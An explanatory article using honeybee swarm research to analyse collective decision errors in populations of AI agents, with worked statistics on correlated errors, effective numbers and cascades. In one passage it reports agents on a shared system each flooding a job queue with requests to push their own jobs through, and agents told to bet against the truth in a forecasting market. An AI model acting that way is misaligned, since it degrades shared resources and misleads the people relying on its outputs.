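# Collective decision errors in populations of interacting AI agents: what honeybee swarms show about causes and remedies

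## How honeybee swarms choose a home, and how a group can choose wrongly

A collective decision error is a wrong choice, or a failure to choose, by a group whose members together had the means to do better. Such errors have become a practical concern because developers now run language models in groups. An agent is a language model, with its instructions, memory and tools, that acts on its own over several steps. A population is a set of agents that can affect one another's choices through messages or through shared records, such as a code repository or a running count of recommendations. A population might pick a software library, rank a list of products or settle on a diagnosis. It can get the answer wrong even when most of its members would have got it right if asked separately. Its members can also repeat one shared mistake, which then looks like agreement among many.

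Honeybees face a similar problem when a strong colony divides in late spring or early summer. The old queen and about half the workers leave the hive, hang in a cluster from a nearby branch and look for a new home, usually a hollow tree. According to Seeley (1982), a colony in a suitable cavity may survive for several years, while one in a poor cavity may die in its first winter. In the 1950s the German zoologist Martin Lindauer worked out how the bees report possible homes to one another. Since the 1990s Thomas Seeley of Cornell University and his colleagues have tested each step of the process with marked bees, video cameras and nest boxes they built. Swarms mostly choose well, and when one fails, observers who have counted the bees and their dances can often tell which step went wrong.

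### From search to departure

*Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (Seeley, Visscher and Passino, 2006, American Scientist) describes how a swarm chooses a home. A swarm may hold 10,000 bees, but only several hundred, the scouts, look for and inspect possible homes. The rest sit still, probably to save energy. The scouts search separately and typically come back with a dozen or more candidates. In one swarm that the researchers filmed in July 1997, the scouts danced for about 16 hours over three days. They reported all 11 candidate sites in the first half of that time, and one site took the lead only in the second half.

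A scout that finds a cavity spends about 15 minutes inspecting it. Seeley (1977) reports that Lindauer's list of the scout's criteria includes shelter from wind and sun, dryness and the absence of ants. Later work found that a first-rate home has more than 20 litres of space and an entrance that is smaller than 30 square centimetres and several metres above the ground.

Back at the cluster, the scout may perform a waggle dance. She runs forward while shaking her abdomen, circles back to the start and repeats the circuit. The angle of the run indicates the direction of the site, and the length of the run indicates the distance. She dances more circuits for a better site. A scout returning from an excellent cavity tends to dance 100 circuits or more, and one returning from a mediocre cavity perhaps a dozen.

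Scouts without a site follow the dancers, apparently choosing among them at random, so the site with the most dancing gets the most new visitors. Each recruit then flies out, inspects the cavity herself and dances only if she too finds it worthwhile. List, Elsholtz and Seeley later modelled mathematically how scouts combine following others to a site with judging it independently.

A scout's support for her site also fades. Each time she returns from it, she dances about 15 fewer circuits than the time before, until she stops dancing and, soon after, stops visiting. If her first dance has *s* circuits and each later one has *d* fewer, she performs about *s*(*s* + *d*)/(2*d*) circuits in all. With *d* at 15, a first dance of 90 circuits leads to a total of 315, and a first dance of 30 leads to a total of 45. A threefold difference in the first dances therefore becomes a sevenfold difference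 in the totals, even though no bee has compared the two sites.

Scouts make the decision at the nest site. When around 15 of them are there at once, they return to the cluster and start the departure. This threshold is a quorum, the amount of support for one option at which the group stops deliberating and acts. The scouts scramble through the cluster, press themselves against other bees and vibrate, and the others respond by warming their flight muscles to 33 to 35 degrees Celsius. The warm-up usually takes an hour or more, so in most cases the dances for rival sites have stopped before the swarm flies.

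### Five nest boxes on Appledore Island

Seeley and Susannah Buhrman tested how well this process works in an experiment published in 2001. They took swarms of about 7,500 bees to Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine, which is nearly treeless and so has few natural cavities to distract the scouts. They wanted each swarm to choose between one good box and several mediocre ones that it would accept if it found nothing better, because picking the only usable box out of five would have tested very little.

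The researchers learned how to build a mediocre box from a preliminary experiment. They offered three swarms a 40-litre box and a 15-litre box, both with an entrance of 15 square centimetres, and all three preferred the larger. When the researchers widened the larger box's entrance to 60 square centimetres, the bees visiting it left, and each swarm chose the 15-litre box.

In the main experiment, each of five swarms chose among five boxes, a good one of 40 litres and four of 15 litres. The good box stood in a different place in every trial, and the people who counted bees at the boxes did not know which one it was. Four of the five swarms chose it. If the swarms had picked at random, the probability of exactly this result would have been 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8, or 0.0064, so they were clearly not guessing. But five trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the 95 per cent confidence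 interval runs from about 28 to 99 per cent.

The order in which the scouts found the boxes tells more than the score. In the first trial they reached a mediocre box nearly four hours before the good one. In the second, many bees were already visiting a mediocre box when the first scout discovered the good one. The good box caught up both times because its visitors advertised it more. Seeley and Buhrman had filmed the dancing of two of the preliminary swarms, swapping the two boxes halfway so that location could not explain the result:

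| | 40-litre box | 15-litre box |
|---|---|---|
| Waggle runs per dance, first swarm | 37.5 | 14.2 |
| Waggle runs per dance, second swarm | 34.8 | 13.3 |
| Number of dances, first swarm | 43 | 13 |
| Number of dances, second swarm | 37 | 15 |

The good box received roughly nine times as much advertising (dances multiplied by runs per dance) as the mediocre one in the first swarm and six times as much in the second.

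Single scouts are much less reliable than these averages. Seeley and Visscher (2008), in *Sensory coding of nest site value in honeybee swarms*, followed 78 marked scouts through seven trials with one good and one mediocre box. Scouts from the good box danced an average of 89 circuits and scouts from the mediocre box 29, but the standard deviations were 93 and 49. One in five scouts from the good box never danced. When one scout was drawn at random from each group, the scout from the good box had danced more in 81 per cent of the comparisons. With six scouts from each group, those from the good box had danced more in all 40 comparisons. So a swarm can tolerate erratic scouts, provided that each site has several of them and that one scout's lapses are unrelated to another's.

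The swarm that failed, in July 2000, chose the mediocre box that its scouts had discovered first. That head start does not explain the outcome, because by the end of the day a different mediocre box had more visitors. Scouts also found the good box, but on the second day the bees that had visited it and the other rejected boxes hardly danced, so the first mediocre box won almost without competition. Seeley and Buhrman could not explain this in 2001. Seeley and Visscher later gave a more exact account, in which two scouts had discovered the good box and neither had danced for it. Almost none of the swarm's scouts knew that the good box existed, so the swarm never weighed it against the others.

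This seems to have been unusual bad luck, since bees have a safeguard against it. In the trials with marked scouts, 12 of the 14 bees that were first to reach a box danced after that visit, compared with 35 of the 64 that came later. At that rate, a lone discoverer would stay silent about one time in seven, and two discoverers would both stay silent about one time in fifty if their lapses are independent. These estimates are rough because they are based on only fourteen bees. A group is most at risk of missing its best option when only one or two members know of it, because counting supporters later cannot recover an option that nobody reported.

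Seeley and Buhrman cautioned that they had called the 40-litre box good because the bees liked it best. The four successes therefore showed only that swarms carry out their scouts' preferences, and the score would have been the same if those preferences had been mistaken. Seeley's unpublished data are good evidence that the preference for the larger box was sound. Colonies survived the winter with a probability of 0.74 in 40-litre hives and 0.28 in 15-litre hives, because the larger hive holds more honey to burn as fuel. People who run AI agents often have no comparable measure of outcomes, and may have little besides the agents' own agreement as evidence that an answer is good.

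### Four kinds of failure

Suppose twenty coding agents all build on the same abandoned software library (a package of ready-made code). The remedy depends on the cause, which we cannot tell from the result alone.

Perhaps every one of them would have picked that library anyway. This is called correlated error, the tendency of agents to be wrong on the same cases whether or not they communicate. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found a marked preference for Python across eight models, and research reviewed in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) suggests that models favour widely adopted libraries over less popular ones that do the same job. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared mistakes can weaken a majority vote. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time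 on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although for 98.4 per cent of the questions at least one model had the right answer. The equivalent among bees would be a shared preference for large cavities if such cavities killed colonies.

Alternatively, a few early agents may have chosen the library for poor reasons, and the rest may have copied them because the repository already contained it. This would be a cascade, a run of choices in which later agents follow earlier ones and their own evidence no longer affects the outcome. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had populations of agents recommend unfamiliar songs based on their titles and lyrics. Their independent baseline was what the same kind of agents chose when they could not see one another's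 choices. When agents could see how many recommendations each song had already received, the choices of all 13 models tested moved away from that baseline, and separate runs with the same songs drifted towards different favourites. A honeybee swarm has some protection against cascades because recruits inspect a site before they dance for it.

A coordinating program may also have closed the question as soon as three agents agreed, before any of them had looked at the alternatives. That would be a premature quorum, one that a group reaches before it has found better options or gathered enough independent evidence. In the medical workflow in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026), two models read a patient's notes and separately judge whether a diagnosis such as sepsis applies, then exchange verdicts and reasons until they agree or reach a limit on the number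 of rounds. A proof guarantees that the exchange cannot get stuck waiting for a message, but not that the diagnosis is correct, so the two models could agree at once on the wrong one. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) adds that, without further rules, a system cannot distinguish a chance agreement, which more reasoning would undo, from one that will last.

The failed swarm on Appledore Island fits this description best, because it reached a quorum at a mediocre box while evidence for the good one was still missing. A higher quorum would have given the scouts more time, but that would have helped only if another visit to the good box had led to a dance.

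Finally, the agents might split between two libraries while the project waits. A deadlock is a lasting split in which no option gains enough support for the group to act. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), agents had to settle on a common number and had no reason to prefer one number to another. They could not do so reliably even without a saboteur, and larger groups did worse. Most failures were timeouts and stalled discussions; agreement on a corrupted value was much rarer. Honeybee swarms also occasionally take off while their scouts are still dancing for different sites. A swarm that does this cannot fly away and seems to have to settle again. The bees' stop signal, a brief head-butt and beep, is a partial remedy. In the model of *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* (2018), a bee that receives several stop signals returns to the uncommitted state.

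A designer can separate some of these causes by experiment. Running the same agents independently removes a cascade but not a correlated error. Allowing more time may prevent a premature quorum, but it is less likely to help a deadlocked group, which has already been taking longer. The causes can occur together, and fixing one may worsen another, as when lowering the quorum breaks deadlocks but makes hasty decisions more likely.

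### How far the comparison with bees reaches

Researchers disagree about whether groups of language models should be called swarms. Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025) took up the question in *LLM-Powered Swarms* after OpenAI named a framework for running several agents together Swarm. They used four criteria from classical swarm research: local and decentralised interaction, simple rules, scalability, and emergence, meaning group behaviour that no single member plans. For their test, they rebuilt two textbook swarm programs with prompts in place of code.

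One program simulated a flock in which each bird keeps its distance, stays near the others and matches their speed. With three birds, the language-model version took about 300 times as long to compute as the ordinary one, and its flock held together less well. The other program simulated ants choosing between a short and a long path. In the 18 rounds of the final phase, the language models took the short path every time, compared with 73 per cent of the time for ordinary code. But the prompt had told them when to explore and when to exploit, so the group can hardly be credited with working that out. Rahman and colleagues concluded that such systems can imitate a swarm but fail on scalability.

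Their conclusion about cost is fair for that framework, but a flock of three is weak evidence about emergence. Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Waggle*, come closer to the classical idea and cite research on bees for it. They trained a single rule that every agent runs. The agents have no assigned roles and see only their immediate contacts. On a task that scatters the necessary information among the agents, groups of 64 succeeded 58.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 15 per cent for simpler schemes. The rule is local and scales to that size, but whether it is simple is debatable because it is itself a language model.

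Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses "swarm agents" for large numbers of simple agents, in contrast to small teams of complex ones. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026) treats the pooling of independent estimates as the core of swarm intelligence, and says that most information-systems research on groups of language models studies the delegation of tasks instead. A system can meet either definition and still decide badly, so it is more useful to ask which parts of the bees' process a given population shares.

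The general scheme seems to apply beyond bees. Reports of uneven quality come in, support attracts further support, and the group acts when one option passes a threshold. Seeley and Visscher point out that nerve cells in a monkey's brain choose an eye movement in much the same way. Activity builds up for each option, the options inhibit one another, and the first to reach the threshold wins. If both insects and neurons use the scheme, it probably does not depend on anything peculiar to bees. But there is no reason to expect the bees' numbers, such as a quorum of 15, to suit a group of agents reviewing code. Seeley, Visscher and Passino concluded from their simulations that natural selection had tuned the quorum and the rate of fading to balance speed against accuracy for one task, choosing a home.

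Scouts and agents also differ in what they can inspect. A scout crawls around inside a cavity, and the cavity's volume doesn't depend on what other bees think of it. An agent may have only text to inspect, and some of that text may be another agent's summary. Agents are more like scouts when they can run a test, such as by installing a software library and trying it out.

Scouts also share an interest in the result, since a bad home endangers all of them. AI agents, however, may work for different users under conflicting instructions, and some may be hostile. Experimenters have made agents bet against the truth in a forecasting market simply by telling them to. Bees never needed to guard against scouts that want the swarm to choose badly, so their process has no evident defence against them.

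AI agents can also explain their preferences, which bees cannot do. A dance conveys where a site is and how strongly the dancer favours it, but not why, so a bee that wants to know more has to go and look. Explanations help when one agent has noticed a flaw that the others missed, but they are dangerous when agents accept a persuasive explanation instead of checking.

The difference from honeybee swarms that probably matters most for reliability is that many AI agents may be copies of one model. Scouts share the same preferences in cavities, but their individual mistakes vary enough to cancel out across half a dozen reports, which together are good evidence about a nest site. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents running the same model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their joint accuracy was 67.6 per cent, no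 better than the 70.2 per cent of one agent working alone. Six agreeing copies of a model may therefore be worth little more than one, and the only way to tell how much more is to measure how far their errors coincide.

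## Measuring how far agents' errors coincide

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a group votes between a right and a wrong answer, that every member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that members err independently, so one member's mistake on a case makes another's no more likely. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority (taking odd numbers to avoid ties), and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member is right less than half the time, a larger group is less likely to have a correct majority.

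If 11 agents are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, the majority is right 92.2 per cent of the time. This figure is the sum of the probabilities that exactly six, seven and so on up to eleven agents are right.

Now suppose that all 11 agents share one judgement on 30 per cent of cases, perhaps because they learned it from the same web page, and judge independently on the rest. Each agent is still right 70 per cent of the time, but on the shared cases the group is no more accurate than a single agent. The group's overall accuracy falls to 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.922, or about 86 per cent. Adding agents improves accuracy only on the independent cases. The shared judgement is wrong in 9 per cent of all cases (0.3 × 0.3), so no group of any size can exceed 91 per cent.

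### How many independent agents a group is worth

The effective number is the number of fully independent judgements that would carry as much information as the correlated ones at hand. The formula for it comes from averaging. Suppose *n* agents each estimate some quantity, such as the cost of a project, and the group takes the mean. Each agent's error has variance *σ*², and any two agents' errors have correlation *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the mean is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

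[*nσ*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rσ*²] / *n*² = *σ*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

The mean of *m* independent estimates has variance *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives *m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

In the example above, *r* is 0.3 because the agents share a judgement with that probability and otherwise judge independently. The 11 agents count as 11/4, or 2.75, independent agents. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, which is 3.3 here. The ten copies of one model that counted as about 1.4 forecasters in a prediction market correspond to an *r* of nearly 0.7. *Decorrelation, Diversity, and Emergent Intelligence* (Fokoué, Babbitt and Levental, 2026) applies the same variance formula to ant colonies and to random forests, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. In both, the correlation between members sets a minimum error that adding members cannot reduce.

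This formula does not give the accuracy of a majority vote. When each agent is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of three independent agents is right 78 per cent of the time, but a majority of the 11 agents, equivalent to 2.75 independent ones by the formula, is right 86 per cent of the time. A different pattern of errors with the same correlation gives a worse result. Suppose the agents never share a judgement, but a fifth of the cases contain a tempting wrong answer. Each agent is right 20 per cent of the time on those cases and 82.5 per cent of the time on the rest, which still gives 70 per cent overall and an *r* of 0.3. The majority of 11 agents is now right in only 80 per cent of cases, and adding more agents doesn't help, because the majority of a large group is wrong in nearly every case with a tempting answer.

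Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that for three or more models, pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all of them fail together. That rate matters because a vote, or any other rule that picks one of the models' answers, must fail when none of them is right. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them missed 17, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted 2.3 per cent. Seventeen problems are few, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the observed rate (3.0 to 8.1 per cent) excludes the prediction. Multiple-choice tests can hide such shared failures because one model among many may guess the right letter. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without answer options, all the models failed on the same 12.7 per cent.

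### A procedure for measuring shared error

Measuring how far errors coincide requires cases whose right answers come from outside the population, such as software tests, recorded outcomes or human experts' labels. Another model's answers are a poor substitute. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers to grade others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

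Every agent should then work through all the cases without contact with the others, which would add errors caused by copying. Running each model several times per case helps to distinguish its consistent errors from chance ones. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, ran each of 38 models five times on every question.

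Agreement alone is hard to interpret, because accurate agents agree by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, explain a standard correction called error consistency. Two independent agents with 90 per cent accuracy are both right on 81 per cent of cases and both wrong on 1 per cent, so accuracy alone leads us to expect 82 per cent agreement. The correction divides the observed excess by the largest possible excess:

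(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose two agents each make ten mistakes in 100 cases, and five of those mistakes fall on the same cases. Both agents are then right on 85 cases and wrong on five, so their observed agreement is 0.90. Independent errors would give an expected agreement of 0.82, so the result is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. For two equally accurate agents, this equals the *r* in the formula for the effective number. If every pair in a group of ten agents had this *r*, the ten would count as two independent ones.

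Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. This matters when there are many options, because scattered wrong answers seldom outvote the right one. It is therefore useful to also measure how often two agents gave the same wrong answer among the cases that both got wrong. With four options, agents that chose at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. That baseline is often too low, since a model may favour certain positions in a list. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) keeps each model's own mix of wrong options and shuffles them across the questions, which shows how many matches such habits would produce alone. Tieman and Markou also allow for tempting wrong answers. For each pair of models, they use the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question draws wrong models towards the same answer, and count only the matches beyond that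 estimate.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A baseline for judging whether a majority can be trusted should include questions with tempting wrong answers, because the group will get them wrong whatever the reason. Those questions should be left out when the aim is to choose which model to add, because any candidate would probably get them wrong too.

The sample must contain enough mistakes. Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that the effective number of a nine-model panel settled after about 200 cases, but those models were wrong on roughly a third of them. More accurate agents make fewer mistakes, so they need a longer test. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, one comparison had only 12 questions that both models got wrong, and its result was not statistically significant.

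An estimate of shared error made from votes alone, without the known answers, can be too high because models also agree when they are all correct. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used this kind of calculation, comparing the spread of five models' outputs with the spread that independent outputs would have. It concluded that the five were equivalent to about 1.6 independent models.

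Researchers can find out why errors coincide by varying one thing at a time. They first run several copies of one model with the same prompt and source documents. Then they change only the prompt, only the model or only the documents, and measure how far the error correlation *r* falls each time. If twenty coding agents all recommend an abandoned library because they read the same outdated guide, *r* will stay high when the model changes and drop when some of the agents get a different guide.

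### How strongly the errors of language models coincide

Kim and colleagues have the broadest data, covering the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both missed a Helm question, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

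Some of this excess presumably comes from wrong answers that would tempt anyone, which the random baseline doesn't account for. But such answers cannot easily explain why some pairs of models agree more than others. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement on errors, and a shared architecture with about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures.

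Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a stricter measure, which corrects for accuracy and counts different wrong answers as disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

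The trend has continued in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had panels of models judge which of two responses to a prompt was better. The table gives their results for 400 pairs. The open-weight models in the test, which anyone can download, were small.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
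|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| All six leading models and the five open-weight ones | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The panel with the lowest effective number had the most accurate majority vote because its members were seldom wrong, but voting improved on its average member by only about one point. A group of very accurate agents can therefore be worth using despite a low effective number, though three agreeing verdicts from it are little stronger evidence than one.

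Kohli's panel shows how much shared errors can reduce a majority's accuracy. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. Over 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which gives an effective number of 2.18. The models' majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent. Kohli then simulated judges that had the same error rates on easy, medium and hard items but erred independently. Their majority was right about 94 per cent of the time. All nine real models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9 per cent of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent.

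Ambiguity in the test sentences seems to explain only a small part of this result. Many of the sentences may be ambiguous, and a model marked wrong on one of them may have given the same answer as a large minority of people. But the effective number was still only 2.67 on the items where at least 80 per cent of the people agreed. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would have had effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8 on this and two similar tests.

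The overlap looks even larger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. It cites earlier research that found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 for people. Some correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. A fair comparison would need people and models to answer the same questions.

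These numbers do not carry over from one task to another. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) compared the scores of Claude, GPT and Gemini models across repeated attempts at several optimisation tasks. The correlations between models ranged from 0.38 to 0.50 on finding a short route through 100 cities, but were negative, down to −0.45, on a molecule design task. A designer therefore has to measure the overlap on the tasks the population will actually do.

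### Identical choices when no answer is wrong

Agents can also cause trouble by making the same choice, even when that choice would be harmless if only one agent made it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several cases among agents running on Claude models. In one experiment, 30 agents with the same underlying model had to build a game together, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work in the code repository) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The agents all started at the same time, so they probably did not copy one another.

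Choosing a branch name has no right answer, so error correlation does not apply. A simple alternative is the probability that two randomly selected agents make the same choice. The 18 matching names alone make this probability at least 35 per cent, even though the number of possible names is practically unlimited.

When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, several in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another experiment, agents each had to create something impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although they could have told one another their plans, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. Similar behavior caused worse problems than duplicated effort when agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth.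 They all sent requests at high frequency to get their own jobs through, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different histories and many will run on other models. It reports no matching trials with people, so the examples cannot show how much more alike the agents were than people would have been.

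Using different models may not add much variety either. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of the applicants for a job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰) would have received no interview. When each firm instead used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20 per cent received none. Some of those applicants may have been plainly unsuitable, but a good applicant whom the models misjudged would have had few other chances.

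### What different prompts, models and evidence contribute

Changing the prompts is the easiest remedy to try, but so far it has done little. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the answer labels and made the models' outputs more random, and the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. All nine models received the same change each time, though, so these results show only that the original wording did not cause the shared errors. Hossain and colleagues tested mixed prompts more directly by giving each of five models two styles of instruction. On their main dataset, errors were as correlated between judges with different styles as between judges with the same style.

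Assigning roles can do more to make agents' errors independent if a role changes what an agent looks for. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), one model played an advocate, a domain expert and a sceptic, all with the same evidence. The advocate's and expert's errors correlated at 0.67 to 0.93, depending on the dataset. The sceptic's errors correlated less with the advocate's on two datasets, at 0.29 and 0.38. But the majority vote came before the sceptic could use its veto, so the advocate and expert could decide the answer together. The three also spoke in turn, so some of the correlation may come from earlier speakers influencing later ones.

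Averaging repeated estimates from one model removes its random errors but not its systematic ones. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* illustrates this with eight estimation tasks. For each task, the researchers collected 30 estimates each from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compared each model's average with the average of a mixed pool of ten estimates from each model. One task was to predict the average share price of an unnamed online retailer, which was $184.63. Claude's median estimate was $145. The average of its 30 estimates was off by 22.6 per cent, exactly as much as a typical single estimate, which can happen only if all 30 were too low. The mixed pool's average was off by 15.0 per cent, slightly less than GPT-5's average.

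Across the eight tasks, the mixed pool gave the best estimate on three and the worst on one, where all the errors were below 1 per cent. Its error was never much larger than the worst model's, but it was sometimes much larger than the best model's. For the cost of rebuilding New York's subway, for example, it was off by 72 per cent, against 41 per cent for Claude and 403 per cent for Gemini. Mixing models is useful mainly to avoid relying on a bad one when nobody knows in advance which will do well.

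The evidence for mixing models is stronger when they check one another. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026), three other models helped settle doubtful answers from the small model Qwen3-8B. Replacing them with three fresh samples of Qwen3-8B reduced accuracy on all three datasets, and by more than 30 per cent on two. On those two, the mixed panel also correctly answered every question that the single-model panel got right. The other models may have been better at these questions, but Chen reports that a diverse group also beat repeated samples of one model when the two were matched in quality.

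Adding weaker models can lower a group's accuracy. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) paired small models, and in six of eight comparisons the mixed team did worse than the better model working with copies of itself. On hard arithmetic, a debate between Qwen and Llama agents reached 33.7 per cent, against 58.8 per cent for Qwen agents alone. The agents could see one another's answers, so some may have abandoned correct ones. In Hossain and colleagues' panels, the models voted without contact. Adding five open-weight models to the six leading ones raised majority accuracy from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent, although the added models were right only 66 per cent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with those of the leading models. The three best models still did better without the open-weight models.

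Choosing models from different developers does not ensure that their errors are independent. In Hossain and colleagues' test, leading models from different developers had an average error correlation of 0.42, and models from the same developer 0.40. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. Tieman and Markou propose a test that needs no known answers. They compress the texts that two models write in response to the same open-ended prompts. If the two texts together compress to little more than one of them alone, the models share many patterns. On separate tests, the most similar pairs by this measure had an excess of shared wrong answers of 0.167, and the most different pairs 0.086. The method can therefore help narrow the choice of models, but even the most different pairs did not make independent errors.

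More sophisticated ways of combining models' answers recover little of the accuracy lost to shared errors. When Kohli weighted each model's vote by its accuracy, the panel's score rose from 72.0 to 72.2 per cent. Chen tried to predict which model would be right on each question, and the best of four methods achieved 9 per cent of the possible gain, which could easily be due to chance. When the predictor was a language model, it chose the best overall model for every question.

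The remaining option is to give agents different evidence. The argument for this is good, but direct measurements are scarce. A random forest gives each tree its own random sample of the data and lets it use only some of the variables at each step. Each tree is weaker, but the trees' errors overlap less, so their average improves. Scouts get a similar benefit from inspecting cavities themselves. The panels described above gave every model the same material, so they cannot show how much separate evidence would help language models. It should help most when the mistake is in the material, as with an outdated guide, and least when every copy of a model would misread whatever it received. For example, if twenty copies each recall a software library's reputation, they are all repeating what they learned in training. Running a test of the library would give them evidence that does not depend on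 that training, though all twenty may still misinterpret the result.

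## Measuring how far agents follow one another

Agents that would make different mistakes alone can make the same one if they see one another's choices. Following is often sensible, because another agent's choice is evidence about which option is better. But an agent that only follows adds no new information, and later agents may still count its choice as independent evidence.

In 1992 economists published two models of how sensible individuals can go wrong together in this way, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). The second is easier to work through by hand.

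### A cascade step by step

Suppose agents choose one after another between two software libraries, A and B, each equally likely at the start to be the better one. Every agent runs a private test that favours the better library 70 per cent of the time, and the tests err independently. Agents see all earlier choices but not the test results behind them. If an agent's evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own test result.

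Say the first agent's test favours A. It has no other information, so it chooses A. The second agent can infer this result from the choice. If its own test also favours A, it chooses A. If its test favours B, the two results cancel out, and it follows its own test and chooses B. Either way, its choice reveals its test result.

Suppose that the first two agents have both chosen A and the third agent's test favours B. The third agent knows of two results for A and one for B. By Bayes' rule, each result for A multiplies the odds on A by 0.7/0.3, and each result for B divides them by the same factor. The odds are therefore 7 to 3, so there is a 70 per cent probability that A is the better library, and the third agent should choose A despite its own test. It would have chosen A whatever its test result, so the fourth agent learns nothing from its choice. The fourth agent is therefore in the same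 position as the third, and so is every agent after it.

If the first two agents disagree, their results cancel out and the third agent starts afresh. A cascade therefore begins as soon as one library leads by two choices. The sequence A, B, B doesn't start a cascade, because B leads by only one. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) treats the lead as a random walk that moves up or down by one with each choice until one library leads by two.

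The probability of a wrong cascade follows from the first two tests. Both are right with probability 0.7², or 0.49, and both are wrong with probability 0.3², or 0.09. In the remaining 42 per cent of cases they split and the process starts again. The cascade that eventually forms is wrong with probability

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.155

The chance that no cascade has begun after ten agents is 0.42⁵, or 1.3 per cent, so the error rate is about 15.5 per cent whether ten or 10,000 agents take part.

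A lone agent is wrong 30 per cent of the time, so each follower does better by following. But the group does hardly better than a majority vote of five independent agents, which is right 83.7 per cent of the time. On average, only about three and a half agents (2/0.58) use their test results before the cascade starts, so the group wastes almost all its evidence. If 101 agents had all chosen alone, their majority would have been wrong less than once in 10,000 cases.

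The result depends on what undecided agents do. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, they toss a coin. The second agent's choice is then weaker evidence of its test result, but the third agent still follows the first two when they match, and the probability of a wrong cascade rises to 24.7 per cent.

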